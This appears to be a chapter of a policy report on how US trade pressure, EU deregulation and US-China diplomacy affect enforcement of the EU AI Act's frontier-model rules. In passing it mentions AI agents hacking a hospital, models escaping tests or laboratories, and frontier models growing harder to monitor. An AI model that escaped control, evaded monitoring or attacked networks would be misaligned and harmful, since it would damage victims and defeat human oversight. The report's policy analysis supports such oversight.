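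The United States has already pressured individual member states. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In the same month USTR opened a Section 301 investigation against Germany alone, over medicine prices (USTR, 2026). France held off on raising its digital tax to 6 per cent, and Greer credited American pressure, according to The Korea Times (2026). Greer has an interest in taking the credit, but the case suggests that one exposed government may be easier to sway than the whole EU.

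Scott (2025), in *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook*, says several member states weakened the EU's position in the 2025 tariff talks by lobbying for exemptions for their own goods. Scott found much less division over technology rules, with the possible exceptions of Ireland and Luxembourg, where many American companies have their European headquarters. The Commission can fine an AI developer without a vote by member states, but it needs their support for a trade response. Member states' different exposure is therefore a bigger problem for European retaliation than for enforcement. The two are still connected, because the chance that Washington retaliates against enforcement depends partly on whether it expects Europe to respond.

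### Access to the European market

Europe's most direct means of answering is the Commission's power to restrict general-purpose models that break the AI Act. The EU could also retaliate against American services more widely. According to Scott, the United States ran an $88.6 billion surplus with the EU in services in 2024 and a $235.9 billion deficit in goods. The United States would therefore have more sales to lose than the EU in a conflict over services.

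Those sales also measure how much Europeans would have to replace. A tax on cloud services or AI models would raise costs for European businesses, and a ban could leave some unable to operate. The threat of such measures is most credible when the Commission directs it at one model that customers can replace with another developer's, and would be least credible against all American AI at once.

Market access is the only lever Europe has used for AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer the AI Office's questions to keep selling their models in Europe, though the Commission has not yet excluded a model from the market.

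### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law adopted in 2023, lets it respond when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The law allows a wide range of responses, including tariffs, limits on trade in services and exclusion from public contracts. A tariff imposed to make the Commission drop a case against an AI developer would fit the law's definition of coercion well.

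Under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, the Commission investigates and proposes, but the member states decide in the Council whether coercion has taken place. That decision needs a qualified majority, normally at least 15 of the 27 states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. One government therefore can't veto it, but a few large exporters could block it together.

The cost would depend on the response. Limits on American software would hurt its European users, and any serious measure might lead to a second round of American tariffs. Steptoe thinks Europe's dependence on American cloud services and AI limits how far the EU could escalate. The instrument would be most useful if its existence made retaliation less likely and the EU never had to apply it. That requires Washington to believe the member states would agree to use it, but they have no record of doing so, and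 Steptoe described the instrument as "untested" in spring 2026.

It has played no part in AI safety. It could contribute only indirectly, by protecting the Commission's freedom to demand that developers test their models better.

### ASML's machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Every frontier developer depends on these chips, so ASML looks like Europe's strongest source of leverage over AI. Steptoe suggests the EU could use the Anti-Coercion Instrument to stop deliveries of the machines.

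The Dutch government ordinarily decides on export licences, under heavy American pressure. According to Elvis Nilsson, the Biden administration forced the Netherlands to limit ASML's sales to China. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would go further. It would make allies tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment, and it would cover the sale and servicing of some of ASML's older machines (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

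EU trade ministers discussed relations with the United States on 30 November, and Greer joined them by video, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cited Politico. When the Dutch minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, asked how the EU would respond if Congress passed the bill anyway, the others thought it was too early to say, according to Elvis Nilsson.

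Stopping deliveries of chipmaking machines to put pressure on Washington would be very expensive for Europe, because ASML and its German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, would lose sales, and Europe's own data centres need the chips these machines make. Outside Europe, it would affect chipmakers, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea, before it affected American AI developers. The pressure would also build slowly, because factories would keep using the machines they have and developers the chips they have. A shortage of new machines could slow the growth of AI over several years, but it would not help officials who had just learned that a model was dangerous.

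Europe has apparently never made the sale of ASML's chipmaking machines conditional on AI safety. The limits on sales to China may have slowed Chinese AI, but their purpose was to keep advanced technology from a strategic rival. ASML gives Europe a strong claim to a place in talks about chips, but threatening to withhold its machines to enforce the AI Act would be too blunt and too costly to be credible in most cases.

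### Whether American rules would reduce the conflict

In late 2026 Washington moved closer to Europe on what frontier developers should do. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and Congress is considering several bills on frontier AI. The United States itself blocked a model in June, so it can hardly object in principle to another government doing so. Steptoe reported in the spring that the administration was again exploring ways to coordinate with the EU on AI safety, including on vetting new models.

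Similar duties in the US and the EU would reduce one source of conflict. A developer that already pays for an outside audit at home loses little when the EU requires one too, and has less reason to ask its government for help. American officials would also find it harder to call a European test unreasonable if their own law required it.

But the fiercest disputes have been about European fines on American companies. Greer complained about the size of Google's fines as well as the demands behind them, and a large fine on OpenAI could provoke the same reaction even if both governments agreed that OpenAI had been careless. Washington might also argue that American supervision makes European supervision unnecessary, and ask the Commission to accept American audits as proof of compliance. That could save everyone work if the AI Office received the full results, but if it received only a certificate,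 the EU would give up much of its ability to find out what developers are doing.

A change of government in Washington might not ease the pressure much because, as Scott notes, politicians of both parties regard the EU's platform laws as trade barriers. Frontier safety rules have so far drawn much less American anger than those laws, perhaps because the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The proceedings it is reportedly preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a better test of how Washington reacts to enforcement. They could open just as the European Parliament judges whether Washington has kept its side of the tariff deal.

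## Whether Europe's turn to competitiveness weakened its safety rules for frontier AI

Besides American threats, the Commission faces pressure within Europe to be lenient with AI developers. Since 2024, many European leaders have argued that EU rules hold back Europe's own companies, and the Commission has dropped or delayed several rules on AI. Critics say Europe has sacrificed safety for growth. Their criticism has some merit for AI law as a whole, but these changes affected the rules for frontier models much less than the rest.

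### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

A 2024 report on the EU economy by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation for much of the EU's weak competitiveness. According to figures Csernatoni cites from the report, only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European, and 11 per cent of EU firms used AI, against a target of 75 per cent by 2030.

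In February 2025 France hosted an AI summit in Paris. It was meant to promote human-centred AI, but announcements of investments worth hundreds of billions of euros overshadowed that aim, according to Harici's *EU Commission drops AI liability directive amid US criticism*. The US vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to criticise European regulation. On 11 February the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people harmed by AI win compensation. The withdrawal became official on 6 October, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025).

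The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, in a package that would also change privacy and cybersecurity law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI part and hurried it through to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules before they took effect on 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about product safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and settled in May. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

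### What changed, rule by rule

The table compares the main changes. All except the first come from the final text of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Outcome | Rule | What happened | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | AI Liability Directive | the Commission dropped its proposal | one less reason to fear lawsuits |
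| Withdrawn | power to give a code of practice general validity | lawmakers removed it | small |
| Delayed | high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | moved from August 2026 to December 2027 | mostly indirect |
| Delayed | high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | moved from August 2027 to August 2028 | mostly indirect |
| Delayed | marking AI-generated content | systems already on sale got four more months | small |
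| Eased | AI literacy | companies must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee a result | small |
| Kept | safety duties for models with systemic risk | no change | full duties remain |
| Kept | enforcement of those duties | began on 2 August 2026, as planned | investigations and fines possible |
| Strengthened | AI Office's supervision of AI systems | wider remit, inspections and daily penalties | closer supervision of their products |
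| Strengthened | banned uses | now include AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | new safeguards for image tools |

The high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI, while the frontier duties apply to a model however it is used. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk because of what an employer does with it. A frontier model has to meet Article 55 even if customers only use it to write poems. A company can therefore gain sixteen months to prepare its hiring software but no extra time for its most capable model. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the law as a broad pause.

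Lawmakers said they delayed the high-risk rules because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to comply, and many member states had not set up their authorities. The Commission first proposed starting the rules only once it had confirmed that enough support was available, according to Mondaq. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for. If the standards are late again, however, companies will probably ask for another delay in 2027.

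Frontier developers had no harmonised standard either, but they did not have the same excuse because they had the code of practice, which probably helped to protect the timetable for the frontier rules. They may wait a long time for a standard, because the Omnibus tells the Commission to request more standards from the same bodies, this time for companies that must follow both the high-risk rules and product safety law.

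### Where the delay affects frontier safety

The high-risk rules do matter for one of the dangers discussed here, serious accidents. They cover AI in critical infrastructure and medical devices, and hospitals and power companies can increasingly build such systems on frontier models. Article 55 requires the developer to assess the model, but it does not require anyone to check that a particular hospital system works safely. The high-risk rules would have required that check from 2026 or 2027, so for at least a year Europe has weaker protection against such accidents than lawmakers originally intended.

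The delay also postpones a duty on the developers. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. Until then, businesses have to rely on the more general information that Article 53 entitles them to. The Omnibus made breaches of the written-agreement duty subject to fines.

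The delay could permanently exempt some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly, and the maker can keep selling new units of the same type. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could escape the rules for years, though AI software changes so often that few products may stay exempt for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Older frontier models have no such exemption and must comply by August 2027.

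### What the Omnibus gave the AI Office

The AI Office already had some authority over AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus made that authority exclusive and extended it to systems built by another company in the same group. It also put the office in charge of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Uuk reports that ChatGPT is covered on both grounds, since OpenAI builds it on its own models and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine.

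National authorities still supervise AI in several sensitive areas, including regulated products, law enforcement, border control, the courts and critical infrastructure, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If a recruitment company in Germany builds a tool on an OpenAI model, German authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

For the systems in its remit, the office can now:

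- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices
- question employees on the spot
- order the company to keep documents that might serve as evidence
- make a company's promises legally binding
- charge a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates.

The daily penalty could work faster than an ordinary fine. The hypothetical developer with revenue of $40 billion a year earns about $110 million a day, so it could owe up to $5.5 million for each day it refused an inspection, or about $164 million for a month.

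These powers cover systems, and the Omnibus did not extend them to models as such. To investigate a model, officials still have to use the Act's original powers to request information and test the model. But the Omnibus allows the office to use its findings from a system investigation for the purposes of the AI Act, which appears to include a case about the model inside a chatbot. A company might object that officials had used an inspection of its product to get round the limits on their powers over its models.

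Geography also limits EU inspections. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States, where EU officials cannot enter their offices without permission. Mistral, in Paris, is the developer most exposed to a surprise visit.

The wider remit also means more work for the few dozen people who supervise frontier safety, and for their colleagues. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the office must say within four months whether it will act. The Omnibus set no such deadline for concerns about a frontier model, so routine complaints about chatbots could take priority over a more serious but less certain risk. Lawmakers added a clause giving the office "adequate resources", but made it subject to the normal budget procedure and named no figure.

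### The lost route through the courts

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have applied to people and organisations harmed by AI who had no contract with the company responsible. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. To win damages, the hospital would normally have to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm, but most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers. The directive would have let a court order the developer to disclose evidence and, in certain conditions, presume that the developer had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

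Lawsuits like this could make developers more careful even when the Commission is reluctant to act. Unlike the Commission, a hospital suing to recover its money does not have to worry about American tariffs on steel. Disclosure in court might also reveal facts that a developer had not reported to the AI Office.

It is unclear how far competitiveness explains the withdrawal. The Commission's official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Commissioner Jozef Síkela repeated in October 2026 that national governments had been very reluctant. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and wanted the lead committee to propose rejecting it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*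 (2025) accepts that American criticism may have influenced the Commission but notes that the proposal was already in trouble before the Paris summit.

But Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, still wanted to work on the directive. The talks were going badly but had not ended. The drive for simpler rules probably explains why the Commission gave up then instead of waiting for a better moment.

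The practical loss depends on what existing law can do. In *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, the law firm Reed Smith thinks that ordinary civil liability and the revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software, should be enough. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, disagrees. He told Tech Policy Press that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when an AI system acts on its own, and that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating anyone. Benifei has the better argument on cyberattacks. The Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital in the example would probably have to rely on ordinary national law.

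The withdrawal made no difference to the incidents of summer 2026. Even if Parliament and the Council had adopted the directive in 2025, member states would have needed time, usually about two years, to write it into national law. Europe has lost a possible future restraint on developers.

The incidents have revived the idea of an AI liability law. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the earlier proposal "a big mistake". *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Such a law would let victims sue over an escape from a laboratory without first settling whether the AI Act's research exemption applies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested liability rules for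 companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Commission has not made a new proposal.

### What each side expected

Csernatoni warned early, in May 2025, that the EU could lose both democratic oversight and its credibility as a rule-maker by deregulating. She argued that this would not fix the causes of its weakness in AI, such as a shortage of capital and dependence on foreign cloud companies. She also thought the EU's new codes of practice did more to help companies than to firmly restrain them.

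The last point was only partly right, because the final code forbids unacceptable risks but lets signatories set the limits themselves. The warning about credibility has held up better. According to Uuk's summary, a New York Times investigation in September 2026 described the AI Act as a former blueprint that had become a cautionary tale. The delays began only this summer, so it is too early to judge their effect on European AI companies.

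Supporters of the Omnibus said it would make the Act easier to follow and leave its core intact. In June the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) said that the law's main provisions and risk-based approach would remain. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said in the October debate that the EU already had a full rulebook, parts of which had yet to take effect. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" when they asked for more.

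The supporters have so far been right about frontier models, since the duties survived and enforcement started on time. The supporters were less accurate about everything else. The Omnibus is presented as simplifying the Act without reducing protection, but a person rejected by a faulty hiring tool in 2027 will have less protection than the 2024 law promised. Kokalari's argument that the existing rulebook is enough is also weaker while the most contested question about it, how it applies to models in testing, remains open.

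A third group thinks the Omnibus changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they only delay the requirements. White & Case, a law firm whose clients have to comply, largely supports this view, saying the new dates do not materially reduce the work required. No one can know whether the old problems will return until the rules apply in December 2027.

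Raposo's criticism is mostly about high-risk systems rather than frontier models. The claim that the rules are too heavy has less support for frontier models, since most leading American developers accepted the code, and so did Mistral, which has far less money.

Companies and foreign governments may also have drawn lessons from the delay. A business that prepared early for the high-risk rules spent money sooner than rivals that waited, so next time it may wait too. Frontier developers have less reason to expect a delay, because the date for their rules did not move. Abroad, the delay probably damaged mainly the high-risk rules, which California and New York did not copy in their frontier laws anyway.

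### The frontier rules and the will to use them

The turn to competitiveness barely changed the text of the frontier rules. Lawmakers did not amend the articles on systemic risk, the Commission's powers over models or the fines for model developers. They removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which it had never used. They also kept the research exemptions unchanged, but the problem with those exemptions became public only later, so this was hardly a concession to industry.

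The will to enforce the rules has probably weakened more. Drawing on more than 20 interviews, the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. It also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, because doing so could hurt Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, who is centre-right like Kokalari, complained that von der Leyen's annual speech in September lacked ambition on digital policy and that the Commission had neglected liability since the start of its term.

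Frontier safety was also not the main subject when the AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 18 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack. The board discussed industrial AI, small businesses and driverless cars, according to Uuk. Governments shared their experience of AI literacy, test environments for companies, market surveillance and banned uses. The Commission did present an overview of recent technological developments.

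Other evidence points the opposite way. The AI Office began to use its new powers within weeks. By November it was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, a question well beyond the incidents. Soares notes that von der Leyen's speech echoed warnings about advanced AI from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Slow enforcement also has causes unrelated to competitiveness. The office is new, the law on testing is unclear, and American retaliation is a real possibility. Any of these could produce the same caution, so it is impossible to tell from the pace of the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries which cause matters most.

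The budget is a better indication because it depends only on European priorities. The Commission has requested 38 extra posts for the AI Office. Assuming each post costs €150,000 a year, the total would be less than €6 million a year. The investments announced around the Paris summit ran to hundreds of billions, though much of that was private money. If the EU refused the posts, it could not plausibly say that it lacked the means to supervise frontier AI.

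## Europe between the United States and China in AI safety diplomacy

An agreement between the United States and China to limit their developers could cover models that the AI Act cannot reach, such as those that never leave an American or Chinese company. European governments have hosted much of the discussion about such limits since 2023. In 2026 Washington and Beijing began holding their own regular talks on AI risk, with no visible European role.

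### A broker and a third pole

Europe could try to act as a broker between the United States and China or as a third pole. A broker helps the two rivals reach an agreement. It might carry messages, propose wording or check that both sides keep their promises, and its own preferences matter little. A third pole gathers other countries around its own position and tries to make the two powers take that position into account.

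A broker needs the trust of both sides, because either can end the process by walking out. A third pole needs the trust of the countries it wants to lead, but can manage without Washington's or Beijing's. A broker can offer a neutral venue or a way to verify an agreement, while a third pole needs something the United States and China would not want to lose, such as customers or chipmaking machines.

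Europe needs technical credibility whether it acts as a broker between the United States and China or as a third pole. A broker that checks a claim about a training run must have people who can tell when the claim is false, and a third pole needs similar people to write standards that others want to adopt. A common position matters more for a third pole, since Washington or Beijing could otherwise make separate deals with its members, whereas a single small state can act as a broker.

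A government that has just organised other countries against American or Chinese policy will struggle to look impartial.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, despite criticism at home. There, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration recognising that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The summit is the closest any European government has come to brokering between the United States and China on AI safety, but the declaration placed no duties on developers.

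The table shows who accepted the main text at each summit, and at a smaller meeting in Paris in November 2026.

| Meeting | Main text | United States | China | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | declaration on frontier risks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | no | yes | yes | no |
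| New Delhi, February 2026 | declaration on AI's benefits and wider access | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris, November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | no | no | no | yes |

Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. The summit's most useful result was a set of company commitments on safety frameworks, which the EU later drew on for its code of practice. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai). China's government, however, did not sign the ministers' statement.

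France widened the agenda of its February 2025 AI summit to include jobs, energy use and access to AI in poorer countries. About 60 countries signed the summit's statement, including China and the summit's co-chair, India. The United States and Britain refused. Britain objected that the text was unclear about global governance and didn't adequately address national security. France had brought in more countries, but the summit gave much less attention to frontier risk.

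The United States rejoined the other participants at the New Delhi summit, where nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration. The text was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The American delegation rejected global AI governance. Europeans took part but did not lead. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in 2027.

The two texts that both the United States and China signed, in 2023 and 2026, placed no binding obligations on developers. European hosts have persuaded the two countries to agree that AI carries risks, but not to agree on what their companies must do about them. The Bletchley summit did have one lasting result, the International AI Safety Report, which gives negotiators a common account of the risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which reviews the evidence and draws on experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China.

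### Treaties, testers and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Each government can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or pursue the same aims through other measures. National security activities are exempt. Europe showed that it could get the United States to sign a treaty on AI, but the treaty contains little about testing or securing frontier models, and China has not signed it.

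Government AI testers have an international network that includes the United States but not China. Ten members, including Britain, France and the European Commission, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. They have since tested models together to see whether their methods give comparable results. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which moved the emphasis from safety to measurement. The new name was probably easier for the Trump administration to accept.

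After negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, the UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, starting in Geneva in July 2026. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel assesses evidence and has no power over developers.

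China supports UN bodies that the United States opposes, and the United States belongs to a testing network that does not include China. Europeans work in both the UN bodies and the network, so they could pass a testing method or a definition of a serious incident from one to the other without the two powers having to negotiate. This would be a modest form of brokering, and Europeans are not known to have done it.

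European governments have also used the UN to call for oversight. In September 2026 the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, endorsed a joint declaration there on advanced models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). The declaration may have been the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that French diplomats and their partners cited two months later. The Security Council held a meeting on AI the same week.

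### Evian and Dublin

France hosted the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, while the United States was barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The G7 is made up of seven large democracies, and the EU also takes part, so a third pole alongside the United States and China would have to recruit several of its members. At the summit, Europeans could argue for shared access in person with American leaders and developers, but the meeting had no visible effect on the ban.

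Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October was mostly about business. The Irish government, which held the rotating presidency of the Council, billed it as a showcase for European competitiveness (Carolan, 2026, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*). Several people there thought it was mainly national branding. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent speaking slots (Carolan, 2026, *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*). The organisers added one trade union speaker after Irish lawmakers complained.

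At the summit, the government launched a "Dublin Declaration", which it described as a vision for trusted, safe and sovereign AI across Europe. Kitson (2026), in *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*, counts six points of agreement. Safety also came up in the speeches. A co-founder of Google DeepMind called the summer's incidents "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026), and Virkkunen said that hacking by AI damaged trust in it. But the summit was about how Europe should use and build AI, and gave Europe no new leverage over American or Chinese developers.

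EU leaders returned to Dublin on 13 November for their first summit devoted to AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, wanted them to discuss competitiveness, European control over technology and how the EU could contribute to international governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned repeatedly about loss of control, briefed the leaders.

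### The Paris Call

Four days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had held a smaller meeting that dealt directly with frontier safety. About 50 people took part in Paris or online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

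The resulting Paris Call is more specific than any of the declarations from the large summits. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories agreed to:

- build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks
- publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, with a shared public repository
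- share timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control
- give whistleblowers secure channels to report systemic risks.

Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, the stages where it is least clear that the AI Act applies. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so on this point their political commitment goes further than their undisputed legal duties in Europe.

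Nobody can enforce the Paris Call. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves much to their judgement. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

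Only nine governments had signed by 10 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Germany and the EU institutions had not signed, and only three of the EU's 27 member states had. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, but Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer did not. Dozens of countries joined a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026). Child protection is easier to support because governments can back it without taking a position on how American companies build their best models.

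The text was still changing as governments joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an earlier version, which lists only six governments, without Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone, and calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The later version adds "verification", the service a broker would be most likely to provide. The Canadian page says the call is open to new endorsements, so more governments may join. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would put the proposals before the United States and China, which belong to the G20 but did not sign.

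### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have meanwhile set up their own talks on AI safety, which they agreed to start at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first talks took place in September.

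Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The incident channel would let each government warn the other directly, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

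Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said the technology must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI. But Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

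These commitments are still thin. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought these curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

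No published American or Chinese account of the 2026 talks names a European participant. Diplomats may have consulted Europeans in private, but neither power has given Europe a public role. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for an earlier round of talks on AI in May 2024, but in 2026 the leaders settled matters in each other's countries and did not need a neutral city.

European governments have a practical interest in the incident channel. If a Chinese model escaped a test and Beijing warned Washington, no publicly known agreement would require either government to tell Brussels, even if the model was already attacking European networks. The Paris Call could partly fill that gap for American models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share information on serious incidents. No Chinese developer has made the same promise under the Call.

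### Why neither power sees Europe as neutral

China has reasons to regard the EU as an opponent. In 2024 the EU put tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and Beijing later tightened export controls on rare earths that European factories need. The dispute over the war in Ukraine is deeper. The EU has sanctioned Chinese companies for helping Russia and added two Chinese banks in July 2025, and China then sanctioned two Lithuanian banks. The Dutch also limit ASML's sales to China, which directly affects AI. Chinese officials would have to believe that Europeans could keep these disputes separate from an inspection of a Chinese data centre.

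Europe also depends on the United States for its defence, and Ukraine depends on American intelligence. If European inspectors found that an American developer had broken an agreement with China, Washington could press European governments to keep quiet, and Beijing would know it. Even without such pressure, China might doubt a report that cleared the Americans. The United States has less reason to fear European bias, but it can question the need for a go-between when its president met Xi three times between May and November.

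European governments also disagree on which texts to sign. In February 2025, Germany and the EU signed the Paris statement, but Britain refused. In November 2026, Britain signed the Paris Call, but Germany and the EU did not. Only France signed both. Their interests also differ. The Commission has a law to enforce, Germany has car exports to protect, and France wants to lead on safety while promoting Mistral. Britain values its close relationship with American developers and, in June, asked the United States for an exemption for itself.

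### What earlier brokers provided

States outside a rivalry have brokered agreements before, and some of them were much weaker than the EU. In 1981 Algeria helped end the crisis over American hostages in Iran. The United States and Iran had broken off diplomatic relations, so Algerian diplomats carried proposals between them. Neither side trusted the other to run the exchange, so under the final deal Algeria's central bank took charge of an account holding Iranian assets and released the money only after the hostages had left Iran.

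A Swedish example is closer to AI because it involved measurement. In 1976, on Sweden's proposal, a disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how earthquake sensors could detect secret nuclear tests. The group developed and tried out methods for exchanging data during the Cold War, long before the nuclear powers were ready for a full ban. Its work became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban treaty. The treaty has not entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but the sensors have detected North Korea's tests.

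The EU's own main precedent, the Iran nuclear talks, is less encouraging because Europe could convene the negotiations but could not make the United States keep to the deal. France, Germany and Britain opened talks with Iran in 2003, and the EU's foreign policy chief later coordinated the negotiations that led to the 2015 deal. The EU kept seven governments negotiating even though it had its own sanctions on Iran and so was not neutral. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Europeans could not protect the trade that Iran had been promised, because their companies feared American penalties.

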